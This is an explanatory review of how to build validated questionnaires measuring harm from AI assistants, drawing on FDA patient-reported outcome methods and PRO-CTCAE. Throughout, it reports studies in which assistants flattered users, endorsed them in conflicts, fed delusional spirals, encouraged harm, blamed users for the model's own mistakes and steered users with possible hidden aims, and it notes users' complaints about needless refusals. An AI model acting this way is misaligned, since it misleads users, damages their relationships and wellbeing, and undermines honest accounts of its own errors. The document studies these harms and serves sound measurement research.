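# Validated user-reported measures of harm from AI assistants

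## What a user-reported harm measure is and what it must prove

A user-reported harm measure is a standard set of questions about harm people have experienced from an AI assistant, with a rule for scoring their answers. The idea comes from medicine, where researchers turn patients' accounts of pain, nausea or fatigue into scores that drug regulators accept as evidence. The same methods could measure how assistants affect people's beliefs and choices. But users who have been misled or flattered into a bad decision often don't know it, whereas patients know when they feel sick.

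Suppose someone leaves a friend off a guest list, the friend is hurt, and they quarrel. The person describes the quarrel to an assistant, which replies that leaving the friend out was reasonable. The person likes the answer and decides not to apologize. On a questionnaire afterwards, they honestly give a high mark for "How satisfied were you?" and answer no to "Did the assistant harm you?"

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran an experiment very close to this. They had 800 US adults discuss a real conflict from their past with a model over eight turns. The model was set up either to endorse the user's actions or to disapprove of them. On seven-point scales, people who got the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends than people who got the disapproving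 one. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair".

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint of the work, lists the statements used to score willingness to make amends, including "I should apologize for what happened." None of them mentions the assistant. The researchers found the effect by comparing the average scores of two randomly assigned groups, and one person's answer of four out of seven would not have shown it. The model used for comparison disapproved of users, so some of the difference may come from criticism pushing people toward an apology. The researchers also deliberately chose ambiguous quarrels, so nobody can say which participants were wrong to believe they were in the right.

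### Conduct, effect and felt harm

A question about the quarrel could measure what the assistant did ("It took my side"), what effect that had ("I am less inclined to apologize"), or what the user felt as harm ("The advice cost me a friendship"). Each can occur without the others. For example, an assistant can flatter someone who ignores it, and a user can feel wronged by accurate advice. Participants in a workshop summarized in the Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* similarly separated harmful outcomes from the mechanisms that produce them and from the user's wider circumstances.

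The usual names for AI harms mostly describe conduct:

- Manipulation is influence on beliefs or choices that works by hiding its aim or exploiting weaknesses in judgment.
- Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.
- Misinformation is false or misleading content given to the user, whether or not anyone intended it.

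Each definition includes something the user may be unable to check. The user may not be able to detect a hidden aim. To judge whether something is "false" or "at the expense of accuracy", the user must know what an accurate answer would have been. A user can usefully report that the assistant agreed with nearly everything, but judging whether the agreement was *unwarranted* requires an outside standard.

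Researchers also use "sycophancy" for quite different behaviors. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreement with factual errors, endorsement of a user's side in a personal conflict, support for existing political views, and failure to question how the user framed a situation. An item such as "The assistant agreed with what I said" would detect some of these and miss others. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user writes "I think I did something wrong," and the model flatters the user by contradicting them, answering that they did what was right for them.

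### Four steps between an event and a report

For a harmful event to show up as a reported harm, the user has to get through four steps. They notice that something happened. They attribute it to the assistant, as opposed to their own reasoning or a bad week. They judge it harmful. And they are willing to say so. In symbols, for someone the assistant really did affect:

P(report) = P(notice) × P(attribute | notice) × P(judge harmful | notice, attribute) × P(say so | all three)

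If seven in ten people get past each of the four steps, only 24% of those affected report the harm (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The user in the quarrel probably doesn't get past the first step. Someone who does notice the flattery may still believe their new certainty came from thinking the matter through, or may decide that a bit of encouragement did no damage. Others may recognize the harm but be too embarrassed to report it.

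When users report less harm, the assistant may have become less harmful, or its harm may have become harder to notice, and it is impossible to tell which from the reports alone. For example, if a developer released a version whose flattery was subtler, fewer users could notice and report it even as its effect on them grew. Users can also report harm that the assistant did not cause, such as when they blame it for a decision they would have made anyway.

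A question's target determines how many of the four steps it depends on. "Did the assistant's advice harm you?" depends on all of them, while "How often did the assistant disagree with you?" requires only that the user noticed and will answer candidly. The apology statements in the experiment don't depend on noticing, attribution or judgment, but as a result they mean little without a comparison group.

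General wariness of AI is a poor substitute for noticing its flattery. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a flattering reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted the source less and rated the reply lower, but the flattery influenced them about as much. So a user who truthfully reports "I don't really trust it" may still have been influenced.

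### Four ways to assess an outcome

In medicine, a patient-reported outcome (PRO) is a report that comes directly from the patient, with no one else interpreting it. *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (October 2025), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, lists PROs alongside three other types of assessment. All four have a plausible counterpart for AI assistants.

| Type in the guidance | Where the score comes from | Counterpart for AI assistants | Example from the quarrel |
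|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-reported | The patient | User-reported harm measure | "I felt pushed toward one view of the quarrel" |
| Observer-reported | Someone who sees the patient in daily life, such as a parent | Report by a partner, parent or friend on visible behavior | How often the user contacted the friend that month |
| Clinician-reported | A health professional using trained judgment | A trained reviewer's rating of the conversation log | How far the replies endorsed the user without good grounds |
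| Performance | A standard task the patient carries out | A test of knowledge or judgment | A letter to the friend, scored for whether it apologizes |

In a study by Cheng and colleagues, participants wrote a letter to the other person in a dispute. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering replies. Participants did not have to notice any effect of the replies for this difference to appear.

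The FDA recommends patient reports mainly for feelings that only the patient can know, such as pain or itch, and for everyday functioning. It discourages proxy reports, in which someone else answers as if they were the patient. A parent can count how often a child scratches but should not rate how badly the child itches. By the same rule, a husband could report that his wife now checks every decision with an AI assistant, but not how manipulated she feels.

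When patients cannot report for themselves, the agency advises changing what is measured. Children under about two cannot rate their pain, so researchers measure visible pain behavior and label it as pain behavior. This seems to me the most useful part of the guidance for AI harms.

Being in pain is the same as feeling pain, but people can be manipulated without noticing, or wrongly feel that they have been. A questionnaire can measure whether people feel manipulated, but researchers need a log, a test or an experiment to measure the manipulation itself.

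### Concept, context and fitness for purpose

The FDA guidance relies mainly on two terms. The concept of interest is the specific thing a measure is meant to assess. The context of use is the people, setting and decision for which someone will use the score. A measure is "fit for purpose" when the evidence behind it is strong enough for that context.

For an AI assistant, the concept of interest could be "degree of pressure the user felt from the assistant over the past seven days", whereas "harm from chatbots" is too vague. The context might be a randomized comparison of two versions of an assistant among adults who use it weekly. Evidence good enough for that comparison might be far too weak to estimate how many people in a country suffer harm, or to decide whether a particular user deserves compensation. The agency warns that even moving from a one-day to a seven-day recall period can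 in effect create a new measure.

The guidance is nonbinding and concerns medical products, so applying it to AI assistants is a borrowing.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is consistency. If nothing about the user's experience has changed, the score should not change much either. In classical terms it is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people:

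reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

With a true variance of 4 and an error variance of 1, reliability is 0.8. Researchers usually check reliability by giving the questionnaire twice to people whose condition is stable. The FDA wants the gap to be long enough for people to forget their first answers, but short enough that their condition doesn't change. This is harder with AI assistants because a user may learn between the two tests that some advice was false, and then the second answer should differ.

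A reliable score can still be wrong. The user in the quarrel could wrongly answer "no harm" one Monday and give the same answer the next.

In the modern view, validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. The FDA takes this definition from the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Older textbooks treated validity as a property of the questionnaire, which either was or was not "validated". A satisfaction score from the quarrel may be excellent evidence that the user liked the conversation, but it is close to worthless as evidence that the conversation did no harm.

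A published validation study is therefore weaker evidence than people tend to assume. *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, by Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, tested an established 12-question scale of AI literacy on 122 Americans. Answers correlated only weakly for 47 of the 66 pairs of questions, the scale's original structure did not reappear, and the researchers dropped the scale. The sample was small for this kind of analysis, so the result casts doubt on the scale but does not refute it. The paper also reviewed 43 studies of how fair people find automated decisions. Of these, 19 relied on a single question, and only one offered even a partial validation.

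### The eight-part case for a measure

If validity belongs to an interpretation, someone has to argue for that interpretation. The FDA breaks the argument into eight components, lettered A to H. Here they are as questions about an AI harm measure.

- **A. Why should the user be the one to answer?** For distress, regret or a sense of pressure, nobody else can. For whether the user now holds a false belief, a knowledge test is the better choice.
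- **B. Do the questions cover every important part of the concept?** That includes how often, how intensely and for how long. The agency looks to patients for evidence when a concept is close to their daily experience, and to experts when it is further away. Manipulation needs both, because users know the pressure and may never see the aim.
- **C. Does everyone get the questionnaire in the same, appropriate way?** In medicine this is about trained staff and clear manuals. With AI there is a new temptation, which is to have the assistant ask the questions itself. An assistant that flatters its users might well flatter them through the survey.
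- **D. Do users understand the questions as the developers meant them?** Researchers check this in cognitive interviews, asking people what they took a question to mean and how they arrived at an answer. "The assistant flattered and misled me" fails immediately, since it asks two things at once.
- **E. Does the scoring make sense?** Developers must say whether the answers all reflect one underlying experience or jointly define the concept, and what happens to blanks. If a user answers the mild questions and skips "I lost money", filling the gap with their average would be a mistake.
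- **F. Does something other than the harm drive the score?** Faulty memory, fatigue and expectations all can, and so can different readings of a question by different groups. News coverage and feelings about AI companies are obvious additions. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, flattery did more to raise self-rated rightness among people with positive attitudes toward AI. If those people are also slower to complain, which is plausible but untested there, the most affected users would report the least.
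- **G. Is random error small enough?** This is the reliability question. Agreement among the items at one sitting is usually too little evidence on its own.
- **H. Do the scores track the harm that matters in people's lives?** Developers can predict in advance how scores should correlate with other measures, or which groups should score higher, and then look.

Component H gives a simple test for the quarrel case. If researchers randomly assign people to a flattering or a non-flattering assistant, a good measure of harm from flattery should be higher in the flattering group. Ratings of answer quality are also higher in that group, so anyone who treats approval as a sign of safety would wrongly conclude that the flattering assistant is safer.

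The FDA asks for more evidence where a component is more uncertain. Hardly anyone doubts A for nausea, but A, F and H are all in serious doubt for manipulation. A developer measuring manipulation who spent the whole budget on G would get very consistent scores without knowing what they measure.

### Why thumbs, complaints and polls fall short

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons have no stated concept of interest. A thumbs-up might mean that the answer was correct, friendly, or fast. Approval can also conflict with accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found that users gave lower ratings for respect and satisfaction to the assistant that best kept to correct answers under pressure.

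Complaint forms collect reports only from people who got through all four steps and then looked for the form. Nobody knows how many others had the same experience, so the number of complaints can't be turned into a rate. A survey of chatbot harms in Psychiatric Times (2025) calls itself "necessarily anecdotal" because there is no systematic monitoring. Such collections are useful for learning what kinds of harm exist. *A broad taxonomy of AI chatbot harms caused to individual users* lists more than a dozen, including emotional manipulation and misinformation, and describes many of them as typically underreported. To get rates, researchers have to ask everyone the same questions, including people with no complaints. Cancer trials do this with PRO-CTCAE, a library of questions for patients about side effects.

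Polls do have a denominator, and often a very good sample, but their weakness is the questions. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults. More respondents said chatbots hurt people who turn to them for social and mental health support than said chatbots help them. That is an opinion about other people, which someone can hold without ever having used a chatbot.

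Comparisons over time are also fragile. The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) puts chatbot use at 49% of US adults, up from 33% in 2024, but the 2024 question had different wording and went to a narrower group, so some of the rise could come from the change of question. Even a question that stays the same can miss people it is meant to count. In the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, the psychiatrist Laura Erickson-Schroth points out that many young people take emotional problems to chatbots without labeling them that way. They could truthfully answer no when asked whether they use AI for their mental health.

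## Interviews and first-hand accounts: what users say went wrong

A question about harm works only if people recognize their own experience in it, so medical researchers listen to patients before writing any questions. In a concept elicitation interview, patients describe in their own words what happened to them and what mattered most. An FDA guidance document from February 2022 covers ways to find out what is important to patients.

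There are few interviews of this kind about AI assistants so far, but there are many forum posts, several hundred survey answers and support-group reports, and a few sets of chat logs. Researchers can draw concepts for a questionnaire from all of these, provided they keep in mind who wrote them.

### From open questions to saturation

Researchers begin with purposive sampling, which means choosing people for the experiences they are likely to have had instead of at random. Twenty programmers who use an assistant for code would probably describe much the same annoyances, while people who use it for legal advice, medical questions, school essays or companionship would describe a much wider range of problems.

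Each interview starts with a broad request, such as "Tell me about a time when talking to the assistant affected a decision you made." The interviewer follows the person's account ("What happened after that?") and saves specific questions, such as "Did it ever disagree with you?", for the end. The order matters because once an interviewer has said "manipulated", for example, nobody can tell whether the interviewee would have chosen that word.

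Analysts then code the transcripts by attaching short labels to passages. *Pain in castration-resistant prostate cancer with bone metastases* built its codes from patients' own statements rather than from a theory. All the analysts analyzed the same first three transcripts to check that they were working consistently. With AI users, a remark like "it never once told me I was wrong" might get the code "never disagrees", which the analysts would later merge with similar codes.

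Researchers stop interviewing at saturation, which today usually means the point where new interviews add little or nothing. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* traces the term to the sociologists Glaser and Strauss in 1967. Researchers tested for saturation in *A conceptual model for advanced/metastatic gastric or gastroesophageal junction cancer* by putting 20 transcripts in date order, splitting them into four sets of five, and checking each set for concepts that hadn't appeared in any earlier set.

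"Little or nothing" is open to interpretation. In *The patient experience of hereditary angioedema*, a study of a swelling disorder, 88% of the concepts had come up by the 8th interview and 93% by the 12th. The researchers declared saturation after 16 interviews, although the last four had added the remaining 7%. Under a stricter rule, which allowed no new concepts in the final set, they would have needed more interviews.

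A small calculation shows what saturation can establish. Suppose a share p of the kind of people a researcher recruits have had some experience, and everyone who has had it mentions it. The chance that it comes up at least once in n interviews is

P(at least one mention) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 interviews, an experience that one person in four has had is almost certain to come up. The chance is 88% for an experience that one person in ten has had and 64% for one in twenty. If nobody in the recruited group has had the experience, interviewing more of its members won't reveal it. A study can therefore reach saturation among members of a support group and still miss experiences that only contented users have.

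### Who has to be in the sample

Someone who asked an assistant about a quarrel, liked its flattering answer and never apologized would not reply to an advertisement about AI harm. To reach satisfied users, researchers have to recruit people based on how they used an assistant, for example "people who asked an assistant about a conflict this month". In the interview, they can ask what the assistant said and what the person did next, without using the word "harm".

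The sample should include former users because some of them left after something went wrong, and some realized only later that the advice had been bad.

Minors need separate interviews. *A qualitative study exploring the health-related quality of life and symptomatic experiences* interviewed adults and 12- to 17-year-olds about ulcerative colitis and tested each group separately for saturation, the point at which further interviews yield no new information. An AI study that pooled the two groups could reach saturation on adults' concerns while teenagers were still raising new ones.

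Partners, parents and friends can describe what the user doesn't notice or can no longer report. *Lived experiences of patients with distal renal tubular acidosis treated with ADV7103*, a study of a kidney disorder, is a medical precedent. Its researchers interviewed 6 adult patients, 13 patients aged 6 to 17, and 12 parents. Such interviews supply concepts for both observer-reported and user-reported measures.

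Studying harm from AI assistants takes more interviews than a typical medical study, because users have much less in common than patients who share one disease. *Exploring the patient experience of locally advanced or metastatic pancreatic cancer*, for example, gives a rule of thumb of at least 12 to 15 interviews, with no benefit beyond 25.

### What people have reported so far

The closest thing to concept elicitation is a set of nine interviews that Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, with people who said that chatbot use had detached them from reality. Many had started with practical tasks and drifted into emotional support, role-play or intense collaboration on grand theories. Some lost sleep or money, or damaged their relationships. The researchers also presented the interviews in a poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive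 Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), which calls for clearer terms than "delusion" and "psychosis" because they think these are too loose for such varied experiences. We can't learn much about ordinary bad advice from nine severe cases, though.

For *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) surveyed 283 people with experience of mental health problems, nearly all recruited on the condition that an AI agent had already affected them badly. The researchers used 290 incidents to derive 19 AI behaviors, 21 psychological impacts and 15 contexts, such as loneliness or past trauma. Seven people with lived experience then reviewed the result. Separating behaviors from impacts was useful because the same behavior could have very different effects. In two composite stories based on the survey answers, a harmful suggestion leads one user to distrust the assistant and leads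 another, who is struggling with body image, to physical harm.

Forum posts come from a wider range of people. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, written by 54,014 users in the second half of 2025. About 9.96% of the discussions welcomed sycophancy or related behavior, and 9.46% expressed serious concern about it. These figures come from counting words on fixed lists, so the half-point gap between them is not meaningful. But a questionnaire that counts all agreement as harm would misdescribe many of these users, some of whom said the assistant's validation got them through trauma or isolation.

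In the same posts, users describe how they catch flattery. Some pitched deliberately weak business ideas to see whether the assistant would object. Others asked a different model the same question, or reworded it with the opposite slant and asked again. Users who never try such tests are much less likely to notice flattery.

Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, went through this collection again for concerns beyond flattery and found five:

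- encouraging delusions
- steering users toward a different account of events
- blaming users for the model's own failures
- fostering addiction
- giving psychological support without supervision

One user asked the assistant about a conflict with a colleague, and it agreed with all of the user's suspicions. The user later decided they had been reading too much into things. If interviewed during the week of the conflict, they would probably have said they were satisfied with the assistant.

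For *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) gathered 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums and used language models to sort them into 14 themes. Themes of addiction, relapse, coping and mental strain made up 38.57%. That number is weak evidence even about the forums, because the counts behind it add up to only 1,185 posts, about half the collection, and one of the forums is called r/ChatbotAddiction. The posts are still useful for their detail, such as one user's account of nearly 13,000 messages with a single chatbot.

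### Reports from the affected and from those around them

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Affected people wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the other 90. Raters with clinical experience found signs of delusional beliefs in 102 of the 185 reports. The two groups described different cases and emphasized different things.

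| Feature found in the report | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Chatbot validated the person's beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% |
| Compulsive use | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

Relatives reported more of what is visible from outside, while the affected people reported more of what happened in the chat. This is roughly what one would expect, but the difference is smaller than it appears in the table. The second-hand form included a direct question about whether the person had become isolated, and listed "isolation" again in a checklist of harms. Relatives may also write mainly about the worst cases. Four of their reports described a death by suicide, which could not appear in a first-hand report.

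The loss-of-insight row is the most relevant to self-report. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in a delusional episode may be less able to recognize or report it. If so, a user questionnaire would miss more as the condition worsened.

Chat logs don't rely on users' memories. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained the conversations of 19 affected users, 391,562 messages in all. They read samples, drafted 53 codes, and cut these to 28 over several rounds. A language model then applied the codes to every message. Its agreement with the majority judgment of human coders was moderate, with a kappa of 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The chatbot credited the user or their ideas with grand significance in 37.5% of its messages. This rate applies only to delusional spirals, because the researchers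 left out logs that showed no sign of delusion.

The interviews, the reports and the logs come largely from one community of severely affected people, most of whom used ChatGPT, so they don't count as three independent studies that confirm one another. The Human Line Project supplied both the reports and some of the logs, and Moore and colleagues note that many of their participants also gave the interviews.

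### Taxonomies that start from the literature

*A broad taxonomy of AI chatbot harms caused to individual users* sorts harms from 2024 and 2025 media and academic sources into 11 groups. One group, language standardization, has no counterpart among the 21 impacts in the survey by Chandra and colleagues. People seem unlikely to complain that their writing has become more like everyone else's, even if it has.

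In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a taxonomy that separates how people rely on a companion chatbot from what happens to them as a result, and applied it to 114 conversations donated by 110 adults. They found at least one sign of emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations and observable harm in 10.5%. Counting overreliance as harm would have made the harm rate about six times as high. Some harm never appears in a chat, so 10.5% may be too low.

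### Users' words and researchers' words

Users and researchers often describe the same thing in different terms, and only one group mentions some things. The research terms below come from the logs study and from *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a design code for chatbots written with input from psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners.

| What users describe | Nearest research term |
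|---|---|
| A "yes man" that gives no pushback | Deference (Huang and colleagues) |
| "Beautiful" or "Perfect" in reply to a dull question | Flattery tone (Huang and colleagues) |
| "Would you like me to..." at the end of every answer | Engagement hooks (Huang and colleagues) |
| Being told "you misunderstood" after the model got it wrong | None in either list |
| Refusing to help someone who is anxious | None in either list |
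| No complaint of its own | Reflective summary, i.e. restating what the user said (Moore and colleagues) |

Moore and colleagues count restating what a user said as a form of sycophancy, and it made up 36.3% of chatbot messages in their logs. Users would have little reason to object to it, because it can pass for good listening.

Some users describe being blamed by an assistant as "gaslighting," according to Noshin and Sultana, who consider the problem underexplored in research. One user who kept correcting an error said the assistant had repeatedly sent links to a mental health crisis line.

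Two other experiences in the forum posts fit poorly with the researchers' lists. One user believed in a project because of the assistant's praise, then learned that the praise was empty and lost all motivation. The distress came when the user noticed the flattery, so teaching people to spot it could raise their harm scores for a while. Another user had come to treat the assistant as a mother and lost that support when an update changed its tone. This user experienced the change as harm, though developers may well regard a less flattering model as an improvement.

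The same word can also refer to different things. Chandra and colleagues have a category for manipulation and psychological control. In one incident in that category, a person heard noises at home, the assistant told them that past schizophrenia might explain the noises, and the person stopped trusting their own senses. That is a serious harm, but nothing in the account shows a hidden aim, and a careless suggestion could have had the same effect.

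Item writers should not copy wording from the Reddit studies, because the researchers paraphrased every quotation to protect the posters. They also found the posts by searching for 73 keywords taken from research papers, so they could easily have missed people who described flattery in words researchers don't use.

### Who is missing, and how much it matters

Like people who fill in complaint forms, those who post about a harm or join a support group have completed all four steps. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that forums may underrepresent people who quit quietly or see nothing wrong with their use. Minors are also scarce, since Chandra and colleagues recruited adults and only 13 of the 185 support-group reports concerned someone known to be under 18. These accounts can therefore help identify concepts, but they can't show how common the harms are. Morrin and colleagues call their results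 preliminary signal detection.

Developers of medical questionnaires have a good reply to part of this. At this stage they want a complete list of concepts, and they include a concept whether one person mentions it or fifty do. On this view, overrepresenting angry users does no damage, because nobody is counting them. *The content validity of the ANMS GCSI-DD*, a study of a stomach-symptom diary, points out that no statistical test sets the minimum number of interviews. The study aimed for saturation, the point at which further interviews add no new concepts, with a target of 25 patients. Researchers may also draw on social media, as the pancreatic cancer team did when it combined patient interviews with published studies, online accounts and interviews with clinicians.

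I think the reply is right about people who are overrepresented, but not about people who are absent. People can't describe a harm they haven't noticed, however many of them a researcher interviews, but they can describe the circumstances around it. The person in the quarrel could say that the assistant took their side and that they haven't called the friend since. Researchers can get some of the rest from relatives and logs.

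### An illustrative concept map

The map below sorts concepts from these accounts by conduct, effect and felt harm. The last column lists what users can't determine on their own. The map is an illustration, not the result of an interview study. A real map would need the sample described above, followed by cognitive interviews.

| | What the assistant did | What changed | Felt harm | Needs other evidence |
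|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Kept pressing one view; suggested it had feelings for me | I doubt my own memory or judgment; I pulled away from friends | Pressure, guilt, a sense of betrayal | Whether it hid an aim or exploited a weakness |
| Sycophancy | Agreed whatever I said; praised ordinary ideas | I feel surer I was right; I stopped asking others | Feeling foolish; time or money lost on a weak plan | Whether the agreement was unwarranted |
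| Misinformation | Stated things with confidence, then reversed itself | I acted on an answer or passed it on | Embarrassment over work with invented content | Whether the answer was false; which false beliefs I still hold |

Being blamed for the model's mistakes could go in the first row or the third, depending on whether the user came away doubting themselves or just misinformed. Refusals have no row, although users report them as harm.

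## Choosing the harms users can report and testing the questions

Some concepts from interviews make poor questions because users don't have the information to answer them. Cancer researchers had the same problem with side effects. In cancer trials, doctors traditionally record these with the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE), a catalog of 790 entries. Doctors may miss up to half of their patients' symptoms, according to *Validity and Reliability of the U.S. National Cancer Institute's Patient-Reported Outcomes Version* (Dueck, Mendoza and colleagues, 2015). The National Cancer Institute therefore commissioned a version for patients to fill in, called PRO-CTCAE. It is the closest medical precedent for a library of questions about AI harms.

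### From 790 side effects to 124 questions

*Development of the National Cancer Institute's patient-reported outcomes version* (2014) describes how the developers reviewed all 790 entries and judged 78 suitable for patients to report, leaving the rest to doctors. Patients can feel nausea or numbness, but they can't feel their liver function getting worse, so doctors still measure that with laboratory tests.

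Each of the 78 symptoms has a plain name and one to three questions about it. All 124 questions cover the past 7 days.

| What the item measures | Example | Symptoms with this item | Answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | How often did you have vomiting? | 25 | Never to almost constantly |
| Severity | How severe was your pain at its worst? | 51 | None to very severe |
| Interference | How much did sudden urges to urinate interfere with daily activities? | 25 | Not at all to very much |
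| Presence | Did you have any unusual darkening of the skin? | 21 | No or yes |
| Amount | Did you have any hair loss? | 2 | Not at all to very much |

The developers then tested the wording in three rounds of cognitive interviews with 127 patients. At least 20 patients answered each item in each round, and if three or more had trouble with an item, the developers rewrote it and tested it again. Patients had no difficulty with 63 of the 80 draft symptom names. The developers reworded the other 17, and by the third round patients had no difficulty with those either.

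For the main validation study, Dueck and colleagues enrolled 975 adults who were receiving or about to start chemotherapy or radiation at nine US cancer centers and practices. Of these, 940 answered the items on a tablet in the waiting room, and 852 answered them again one to six weeks later. The researchers compared the answers with an established quality-of-life questionnaire, with clinicians' ratings of how well patients were functioning, and with facts such as the type of cancer.

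Of the 124 items, 119 met the study's criteria for validity. The criteria were lenient, since an item could pass with a single statistically significant correlation of 0.1, which accounts for 1% of the variation. About 100 items still passed under stricter significance tests. The five items that failed covered nosebleeds, rash, soreness at an injection site and pain during vaginal sex, which were all fairly uncommon in the sample.

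Eighty patients answered the questions again about a day later as a check on reliability. Of the 49 items tested, 36 reached a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum, and the median was 0.76. Some patients may have remembered their first answers, which would make these figures too high. When patients said they had got better or worse overall, scores moved in the expected direction for 23 of 27 items, but the typical shift was less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

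A study of AI harms would have more trouble finding enough people with rare experiences. If 1% of users lost money on an assistant's advice in a given week, a sample of 940 would include about nine. Dueck and colleagues made sure that at least 15% of their patients were in poor condition. AI researchers could likewise seek out people who had recently acted on an assistant's financial or legal advice.

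User-reported measures of harm from AI assistants would also need different comparisons. Checking one patient questionnaire against another is reasonable for nausea, because patients know whether they feel sick. But users who haven't noticed an assistant's flattery will leave it out of both questionnaires, so the two will agree even though both miss it.

### What a critical review found

In *Assessing patient-reported adverse events in oncology*, Knoerzer, Kron and colleagues judged the three original validation papers against COSMIN, an international set of criteria for patient questionnaires. They found sufficient information on only two of ten criteria and none on five. The cognitive interviews impressed them most.

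Some of the reviewers' criticism is too harsh. Dueck and colleagues reported 127 planned tests of differences between groups, 110 of which came out in the expected direction, but the reviewers wrote that no such tests were reported. The reviewers also excluded studies of translated versions. One of these, *Validity and reliability of the simplified Chinese patient-reported outcomes version*, covers 1,555 patients and includes two of the analyses that the reviewers found missing.

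The reviewers' main criticism is harder to answer. PRO-CTCAE is a list of separate items, and the original papers give no rule for choosing among them or combining them into a score. Two trials can therefore cover different symptoms, and a drug company could leave out the ones its drug causes. An AI company could likewise leave out questions on which its assistant does badly. One remedy is to require everyone to use a core set of questions. The validation study did something similar, including 20 core symptoms in each of its seven questionnaires for different cancers.

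Lee, Dueck and colleagues (2026) are working on the missing score. In *Psychometric Evaluation of the PRO-CTCAE Average Composite Score*, they tested an average across symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 3. Their earlier analyses suggested that one underlying burden drives the symptoms, but they think there is also a case for treating the burden as the sum of the symptoms.

Despite these gaps, PRO-CTCAE is well established. The National Cancer Institute's PRO-CTCAE web page, updated in June 2026, lists more than 60 languages and a version for children.

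### Sorting AI harms by what users can know

Researchers choosing which AI harms to ask about have to judge each experience separately, because manipulation, sycophancy and misinformation each include some experiences that users can report and some that they can't. For example, a user misled by an assistant can report how embarrassed they were when a colleague corrected them, but not which of the assistant's other answers were false.

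| Experience | What the user knows | Where the evidence should come from |
|---|---|---|
| Distress after a conversation | Only the user knows it | User's report |
| Regret about a decision | Only the user knows it, though not always what caused it | User's report, plus a comparison group for the cause |
| Feeling pressed to agree | Only the user knows it | User's report |
| Flattery | The user sees the praise but may not be able to tell whether it was deserved | User's report of the praise, and a reviewer's rating of whether it was deserved |
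| Refusal to drop a subject | The user sees it happen but may forget or miscount | User's report, checked against the conversation log |
| A hidden aim, such as steering users to a sponsor's product | Nothing, unless it comes to light | Experiments, logs and company documents |
| A false statement the user believed | Nothing, until they find out | Fact-checking, or a test of what the user now believes |

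The last row has a partial parallel in medicine. The FDA suggests performance tests when patients may not remember accurately how well they function in daily life. Similarly, a knowledge test can identify users' mistaken beliefs without requiring them to know that they are mistaken.

The parallel with PRO-CTCAE is weaker for hidden aims. When its developers excluded liver function, doctors already had a reliable test for it, but there is no routine test for whether an assistant is steering someone. Users' suspicions are therefore worth collecting, because some will be right and a sudden rise could prompt an investigation. But the score should be called "suspected manipulation", and a low score doesn't mean that no manipulation occurred.

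### How a cognitive interview works

Once researchers have chosen what to ask, they need to find out how people understand the questions. Cognitive interviews usually follow a model in which people answer a survey question in four stages. *Cognitive Interviewing to Improve Infant and Young Child Dietary Assessments*, a study from Nepal, gives sample probes for each stage. Adapted to AI assistants, they might look like this:

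- Comprehension: "What does 'pressure' mean to you here?"
- Recall: "Which conversations did you think of, and how do you remember them?"
- Judgment: "How did you decide whether that counted?"
- Choice of answer: "Why did you pick 'rarely' and not 'never'?"

The FDA recommends writing down the intended meaning of every question and answer option beforehand, so that researchers can compare it with what interviewees understood. It also wants the interviewees to include people with weaker reading and number skills.

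In *Asking the right questions to get the right answers*, Holch, Warrington and colleagues (2016) had 60 British cancer patients think aloud in interviews while answering 21 questions about side effects, then asked about any questions that had given them trouble. They revised the wording after each round of 20 patients. On average, 36% of patients had a problem with a given question.

Some patients took "nauseous" to mean dizzy. Six patients in the first round thought a question about pain covered only pain from their cancer. One said the honest answer would be "none" because the pain came from a blood clot, not from chemotherapy. The researchers changed the question to ask about pain or discomfort "anywhere on your body", so patients no longer had to work out the cause. A question about AI harm that includes "because of the assistant" also requires users to work out the cause.

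Of the 33 changes, 68% concerned the answer options. Holch and colleagues had combined a symptom and its consequences in one answer, such as feeling quite sick and eating or drinking less than usual. A patient who felt very sick but ate normally had no answer that fit. PRO-CTCAE has separate questions for severity and interference, and its answer options needed no changes after the interviews. The two projects also differed in other ways, but the comparison is a good reason to ask about one thing per question.

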